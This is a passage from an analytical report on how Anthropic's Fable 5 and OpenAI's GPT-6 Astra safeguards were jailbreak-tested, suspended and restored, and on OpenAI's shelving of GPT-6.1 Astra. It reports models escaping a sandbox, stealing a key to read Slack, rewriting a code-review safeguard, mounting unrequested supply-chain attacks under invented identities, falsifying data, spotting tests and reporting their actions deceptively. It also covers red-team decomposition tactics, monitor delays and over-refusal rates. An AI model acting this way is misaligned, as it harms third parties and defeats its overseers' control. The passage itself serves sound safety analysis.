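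The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that the new safeguards also fire on about 5% of a legitimate user's ordinary queries. Anthropic's best classifiers for weapons questions had refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundredth of that rate. If one request in 10,000 comes from a serious attacker, classifiers that catch every attack but fire on 5% of all requests will block 499 legitimate requests for each attack.

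Mowshowitz still thinks the trade-off was worthwhile. He argues that a user who found Fable 5 too restrictive could keep using Opus 4.8 for everything, so a model that hands one query in 20 to Opus 4.8 was an improvement. This is convincing for someone who writes software and occasionally triggers a classifier, but much less so for a security specialist whose work falls mostly inside the margin. Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner. The system card's description of the cyber safeguards gives no false positive rate.

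### What testers found before launch

Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", not to be unbreakable. This standard is more definite than any in its safeguards report for Opus 4, but Anthropic did not say that it would delay the launch if the classifiers fell short.

Most testers worked on a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a system. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had stopped the model rather than that it lacked the ability.

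| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a malicious task; no reliable way to complete long tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
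| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five more trying another method | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
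| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No answers to harmful single questions |

The unnamed partner and the institute both tested the launch version with single questions. The partner tried known jailbreaks and none of them worked, but the institute's team developed a new jailbreak within hours.

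Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it reserves the term for methods that unlock most or all hacking tasks, including long ones. It has good reason to care most about long tasks, since a model that carries out an attack is more dangerous than one that answers questions about it. But the institute's method worked on questions in more than one area of hacking, and in two days the team had partly extended it to longer tasks. The institute was still improving the method when Anthropic launched the model.

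In a statement in the system card, the institute calls its results interim and warns against comparing them with its tests of other models, partly because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, so Fable 5's safeguards may well have been stronger than GPT-5.5's, but the institute did not claim this. Delaying the launch by a week or two could have allowed time to find out whether the attack would work on long tasks.

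The bounty results are weaker evidence than their size suggests. If Anthropic's estimate of the hours is right, the average public attempt took about half a minute, so most were probably quick tries. Unlike many real attackers, participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back a step after a block. By the rule of three, a search of this length also sets only a loose upper limit on how often universal jailbreaks turn up.

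Most of the outside work was also on Opus 4.8, with a probe trained separately for that model. Anthropic acknowledges that this system is similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs used a jailbroken Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, something that model rarely manages even without safeguards. If the same method worked on Fable 5, the attacker would have a model that succeeds about ten times as often.

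According to SC Media, Anthropic said the tasks in its automated test were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Almost all of this evidence reached the public through Anthropic. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the outside research centre Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is but does not test the models.

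### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Within days of the launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

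Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. According to *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article by aicentral, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that day or the next. Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on Friday afternoon.

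The public account of the government's reasons comes mainly from unnamed officials. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects what they and others told American news outlets. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Politico reported that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyber attacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence officials had.

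Anthropic disputes much of this. A source familiar with its position told Fortune that the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Both versions may be partly true, since a day of talks could have ended in a 90-minute ultimatum. But if Jassy first called on Thursday evening, officials would have had to contact Anthropic almost immediately for "nearly 24 hours" to be accurate. Anthropic also told Semafor that it blocks its products inside China and that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

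Amazon's spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Politico's source said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and sells rival models, as aicentral points out. A ban on Fable 5 would hurt Amazon's investment but could help its own products, so its financial interests alone do not explain the warning.

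The order covered both models and applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. There is no direct evidence that this dispute influenced the order, but it may have made both sides less willing to trust each other's account of the danger.

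### Does a narrow jailbreak justify withdrawal?

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had no transparent process or technical basis. It argued that if the government treated every developer this way, the release of new frontier models would essentially stop.

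That argument has good support. The AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, including GPT-5.5, and the government let OpenAI keep selling that model. The model behind Fable 5 was somewhat better at hacking, so a failure of its safeguards could do more harm. But if that is why the government treated the two models differently, it had not published a standard from which either company could have known this in advance.

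Anthropic's claim that the finding was harmless is harder to judge. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which was not in its earlier statement. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Its post does not give the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed, so readers cannot check the comparison from the post.

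Even if the comparison is right, it shows only that these answers gave attackers little. The technique might have produced much more dangerous answers on harder targets. Anthropic could have tested this by applying the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, such as most of the Firefox trials. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability unique to its strongest models, but it does not describe such a test.

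Anthropic also calls the behaviour a borderline case inside the safety margin, involving only routine defensive work. This description fits its published categories when applied to finding well-known flaws. It fits the exploit code less well, because the same categories list exploit development as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Defenders do write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, and Anthropic may have meant this kind of code, but outsiders would need to see it to decide.

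On 12 June the government had reason to worry about unknown risks. The AI Security Institute had taken only two days to get from single answers to several steps of a malicious task, and someone could perhaps have extended Amazon's technique as quickly. If officials really had evidence that a hostile group was using the technique, a short suspension while experts investigated would have been defensible.

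An export control was a poor way to achieve this. It applied to foreign security researchers but not to American criminals, and it stopped both only because Anthropic did not check nationality. It also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders who were using it. They already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way to bypass Fable 5's classifiers gave them nothing new.

Customers who lost access could also turn to open-weight models, which no government can recall. According to aicentral, the Chinese company Z.ai announced one, GLM-5.2, within a day of the order and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. CAISI's tests later showed that GLM-5.2 would readily build attacks on software. Withdrawing a model makes the public safer only to the extent that would-be attackers do not switch to a similar one.

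### The repair and the return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier against the behaviour the report described. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on security assessments. The Commerce Department removed the controls from both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

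Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the vagueness of the leaked answers matters as much as the percentage. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique. Neither it nor OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show how long a skilled team would need to find another.

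CAISI examined the safeguards as a whole, and Tom's Hardware reports that it did so before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists came to think highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had on 12 June. The order would then look hasty, unless officials had another reason for it, such as the suspected Chinese access.

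Users got a slightly more restricted model than before. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Engineers usually widen a safety margin to catch more attacks, but here the company also got permission to sell its product by accepting more false positives.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly and to share its fixes for independent testing. These measures build on the 2 June executive order on advanced AI. They would help most if testers had time to finish before a launch. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and aicentral reports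 that officials raised no objection when the company told them of its plans.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic drew a practical lesson from the dispute, which was that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none to decide when to step in. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An early version, published after Fable 5's return, scores each jailbreak on four axes:

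| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available models or tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
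| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because a fix will take a long time, because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another one, or because it has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software.

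If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have a high capability gain. If it worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but the other axes would still count, and assessors could raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and present in so much software. If the same jailbreak got a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

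This is a sensible way to compare dangers, because an answer anyone can get elsewhere helps an attacker little. If Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right, Amazon's finding would also score CJS-0. A government using the scale would then have had no reason to act on the jailbreak alone.

The moving baseline has the same weakness as the marginal risk argument for open-weight models. If a rival releases a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a jailbreak can fall from high to informational severity without anyone fixing it. The scale has no fixed limit to prevent this.

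The rule that stops the scoring at zero can also underrate a technique, because a first report often covers only what the finder happened to try. If the institute's earliest successes with Fable 5 had involved only well-known flaws, the scale would have rated them informational, two days before the same approach produced several steps of a malicious task. Assessors should therefore score what a technique can do after someone has tried to extend it, and treat the level as provisional until then.

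### Should a developer write its own grading scale?

An obvious objection is that Anthropic helped write the scale others will use to judge its failures, just after a jailbreak had cost it nearly three weeks of sales. The scale gives a lot of weight to what other models can do, which supports the position Anthropic had taken against the government.

The draft includes some protection against leniency. The computed level is a floor, so a company cannot argue for a lower rating of a serious finding at the end of the process. Anyone who knows the four scores can repeat the calculation. Anthropic has also asked for criticism, and its partners include competitors. Developers know more than anyone else about how jailbreaks work, so a scale written entirely without them might be worse.

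The floor helps much less if the company also chooses the scores. Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to check, because someone has to decide which rival models to try, how hard to try them, and whether their output is as good. A developer that wants a low level can get one without lying by testing many rivals until one succeeds. Other AI companies are not ideal judges either, since they will want lenient treatment when their own models fail. Amazon was in an especially odd position because it reported the jailbreak and then helped draft the scale while holding a large stake in the company concerned.

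Outside scoring would remove most of this problem. CAISI, the AI Security Institute or the independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could measure capability gain. Companies could then still influence the wording of the scale without controlling the results.

A severity level also has to lead to some action. In its post on the redeployment, Anthropic promises to start preliminary repairs immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It does not say what level would lead it to take a model off sale, which was the question in June.

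### Fable 5.1 and the first use of the scale

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, again with a less restricted version for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the four axes and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, which was released in July. According to the card, such a jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and universal, and the model would have to give attackers a great deal of extra ability.

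This is weaker than Anthropic's June claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might well rank below critical. The card's section on attacking the safeguards does not assign a level to any individual finding, so readers cannot tell whether the worst one was low, medium or high.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks, none of them universal. Anthropic's policy allowed one of these outright. In the other ten, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and hid the overall goal from the model. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Each method took a lot of manual work and suited only its own task.

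On the CJS scale, these breaks would probably score low for breadth and ease of weaponisation. Their score for capability gain depends on whether the weaker model could have done the tasks alone. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without help, but reports no test of this. The capability gain score matters most, and running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have determined it with little effort.

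Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 100 borderline questions and to none of 100 harmful ones. In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The section lists no test by the AI Security Institute, whose team had made the most progress against Fable 5's launch safeguards in the shortest time.

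Anthropic also narrowed what the classifiers block. Any user can have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source. In some of Gray Swan's tests, the model found a flaw and wrote an input to demonstrate it, which the current policy permits. Under the narrower policy, Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer defensive requests than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5.

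In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do work that, by Anthropic's description, was mostly reading code and finding its flaws. The government forced the model off the market over their report. Less than three months later, any customer could ask its successor to do the same work without a jailbreak.

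## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one release restricted, one shelved

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group. By the end of the month, it had shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI had built most of their earlier safeguards to stop people from misusing a model. With the Astra models, OpenAI also had to judge whether they might do serious harm that nobody had asked for.

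That question had become urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models taking a hacking test had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from real systems, and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but it was better at hacking than the models OpenAI was already selling.

### Four weeks from warning to launch

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its top level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Weeks before any customer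 could use Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. Later in August, it reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack. The experts then noticed that the browser build they had used lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra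 needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a test on a well-defended operating system, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.5, got less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which committed it to stronger safeguards.

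The rollout began two days after the rating. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, got the model first, and paying users and software developers were to follow within days.

### The tests of the misuse safeguards

The system card reports these results for attempts to get forbidden help from Astra:

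| Tester | What it tested | Result for Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model alone, against a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | Refused 91.5% (59.0%) |
| OpenAI | The model alone, against a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks | Refused 98.2% (10.3%) |
| OpenAI's automated attackers | The model with its other safeguards | Known jailbreaks and variations on them produced no working exploit; new searches found jailbreaks that did draw help with exploits |
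| Four private red-teaming organisations | The safeguards, with feedback on what each layer had blocked | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
| SecureBio | The biology safeguards | Refused 82.9% of requests that it should refuse (66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones (99%) |

The comparison in the first two rows favours Astra, because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style. It still answered about one in 12 of the cyber prompts, and the classifiers have to catch those. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, so most of the reported gain seems to come from Astra's own refusals.

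OpenAI says it has added mitigations for the new jailbreaks its attackers found. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal rules, which makes a jailbreak easier to find. The card does not include the number of jailbreaks they found or how long each took to find.

The private testers found no serious jailbreak, which is more encouraging. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model kept. But the card doesn't state how many hours the testers spent, so a reader cannot apply the rule of three to their result. The AI Security Institute, which had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, does not appear among the teams that attacked Astra's misuse safeguards.

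### One model, several levels of access

OpenAI sets different limits on Astra for different users. Accounts it considers high-risk get a version that refuses most security work that could be used for both defense and attack. Ordinary users get the standard limits. Vetted defenders can get a setting called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI planned to open up gradually after an initial group of testers had tried the advanced functions.

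In OpenAI's tests, the public version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. On authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests that fall outside the programme's purpose.

The published tests only partly explain this split. The capability results show which functions were too dangerous to offer everyone, and the jailbreak results had to show that the public could not use jailbreaks to reach them. OpenAI does not say which result, if it had been worse, would have kept Astra from the public altogether. Its internal Safety Advisory Group worked from a fuller report on the safeguards, which the card only summarizes.

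Restricted access is a sensible outcome for a model like this. A company can reasonably block too much in the public version if people with a good reason can apply for more access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted some of its functions to vetted users. Both groups use the same model, so a member of the public with a good universal jailbreak might get close to the access vetted users have, or exceed it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not carry this risk because the public had no access to it. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose among the dangers of vetted access, and individuals must switch on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

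### Testing what the model does unasked

None of these access rules help if the model itself decides to attack something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own trained behaviour the main protection against this, with monitoring as an additional layer. To test that behaviour, OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary or difficult work, put an obstacle or a temptation in the way, and counted how often each model overstepped:

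| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| An automated reviewer has just refused a command, and the model tries to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets an access error or a warning and looks for a way past it | 64% | 19% |
| The assigned hacking problem is nearly impossible, and the model attacks a nearby system that is not part of the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated office work ends in harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
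| The same office work, with the usual instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The hacking problem in the third row is a honeypot test, in which testers plant a tempting target to see whether the model takes it. OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face break-in. Astra left the planted system alone in every run and solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model to pass them.

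OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, while looking into duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that stopped unreviewed code from going live.

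OpenAI summarises these results by saying that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned. A forum post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that counts of flags on mundane tasks cannot support such broad claims about a model's alignment, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is fair, but the narrower claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in office work and coding is well supported, since a difference as large as 34 against 73 is unlikely to be chance.

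### The institute's test points the other way

The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It put the model in a simulated hacking test where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nobody had asked for a supply-chain attack, and the targets were outside the task. Other language models simulated every system involved, so Astra could not harm anyone.

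According to OpenAI's card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It offered malicious code to open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the institute made it clearer in the instructions that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500.

The drop shows that clear instructions help a great deal, but few users will think to tell an agent not to attack strangers. Even the lower rate matters for a developer that runs many agents at once. If 1,000 agents were in this situation and each had an independent 0.4% chance of attacking, there would be a 98% chance of at least one attack.

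On 28 September the institute published a comparison of models. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 was also less likely than Astra to do this. A change in the scenarios or the scoring could explain the rise from 12% to 29.2%, even if the model did not get worse.

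The ranking is more surprising, because Astra had looked much better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's tests. Ability may explain part of the difference. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a less capable model may fail partway through even if it attempts attacks just as often, so the number of completed attacks depends on both skill and how often a model tries. But ability can't explain all of it, because a model that always stayed within its limits would score zero, however capable it was. Most likely, Astra has learned to stay within the kinds of limits OpenAI tests for, but does so less reliably when the limits are less familiar.

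### What a test without classifiers can say

The institute tested the model with the classifiers off, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the Astra that customers use would attack a stranger's software. The figure also comes from a scenario that the institute designed to elicit such attacks, and most users will never create anything like it.

The result does show what would happen if the other safeguards missed the attack or were not running, as is common inside AI companies and testing institutes. OpenAI describes an earlier evaluation in which the institute switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability and gave the agents live internet access. The agents were allowed to attack only a set of simulated networks, but the review identified 19 events in which agents appear to have gone beyond that. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from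 another developer. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Estimating from the institute's figure how often such attacks would succeed in the product requires knowing how often the remaining safeguards stop them, and nobody has published that percentage. If it were 95%, regardless of the model's method, 1.5% of runs would still end in an attack. In OpenAI's honeypot test, a monitor that could see everything Astra did caught every successful attack when OpenAI told the model to attack, so a blatant attack would probably be noticed.

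OpenAI's monitor for misconduct runs alongside the model's work, and the company admits that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. On some of the simpler connections that software developers use, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation, and on one it does not run at all. An incident on 20 September shows how long a response can take. A different OpenAI model got onto the internet during training, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

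### Models that recognise a test

In a test of its conduct, a model may realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Capability tests mostly avoid this problem. Researchers look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which were real work, the figure was 0.76%. A later run on similar tasks gave 8.8% for Astra and 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September. The rates are far higher in tests designed to provoke deception. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

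Astra also had low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's other tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and the testers had only three days.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a pass is worth less than a failure. Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable model passes the test 98% of the time. An unreliable one would fail 90% of the time if it believed the work was real, but half the time it recognises the test and behaves perfectly, so it fails only 45% of the time. The chances that the model is unreliable are then

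$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.98} \approx 0.36$$

$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.02} \approx 0.96$$

A failure raises the developer's suspicion from 50% to 96%, but a pass lowers it only to 36%. A pass would lower it to 9% if the model could never recognise a test.

OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding every coding task where either model's reasoning showed signs of suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than Sol, so the measured rates may miss more for Astra than for older models.

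A failed test can also mislead if the model knows the test isn't real. Astra often considered whether the institute's scenario was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. The institute was still studying this when the system card came out. But a model that attacks when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell when it is in one. The institute pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

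### GPT-6.1 Astra fails on its own conduct

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

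In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always describe its actions accurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name.

GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions while doing what users had asked, with no attacker involved. The safeguard that failed was the training meant to prevent this. In contrast, when the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it was deliberately seeking forbidden help, and OpenAI could train its classifiers to block the method.

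That leaves a developer with fewer remedies, since it has no account to ban and no single technique to block. Vetting users doesn't help much either, because an honest hospital or bank is as exposed as anyone else to an agent that exceeds its instructions, and may be more exposed if it gives the agent more access. Restricted release worked for GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions because the main worry there was who would use them.

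Retraining is the obvious fix, but it involves a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are put there deliberately to stop it. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6.

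This is the clearest case among OpenAI's decisions on its recent models of a test result stopping a release. The company gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, without a government order. Outsiders cannot tell how firm the standard was, because OpenAI has published neither scores for GPT-6.1 Astra nor a pass mark. If the standard was that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, it would prevent a decline between models, but it would be adequate only if GPT-6 Astra was good enough, which the institute's figures from the same day call into question.

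GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to its system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra had received a serious flag about once every 1,600 tasks. OpenAI warns that this rate may not apply to outside users. If it did, an agent that completed 50 tasks a day would, about once a month, do something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

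## What company policies and laws require when safeguards fail a test

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of an unpublished standard the company had set for itself. Most release decisions still depend on developers' own rules about when a model is too dangerous to release, and American state laws mainly require developers to publish and follow those rules. The European Union goes further, because the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model under safety rules written for AI.

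A duty to publish requires a developer to tell the public or a government what it tested and what it found, while a duty to stop bars it from releasing the model until something changes. A company can fully meet a duty to publish while selling a model whose safeguards have just failed. OpenAI described the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks in the system card for GPT-5.6 and released the model the same day.

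METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies in December 2025. The three that matter most for the cases so far are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table compares them with the main laws and agreements:

| Text | Who sets the pass mark | Who tests | What must follow a failure | Who can overrule the result |
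|---|---|---|---|---|
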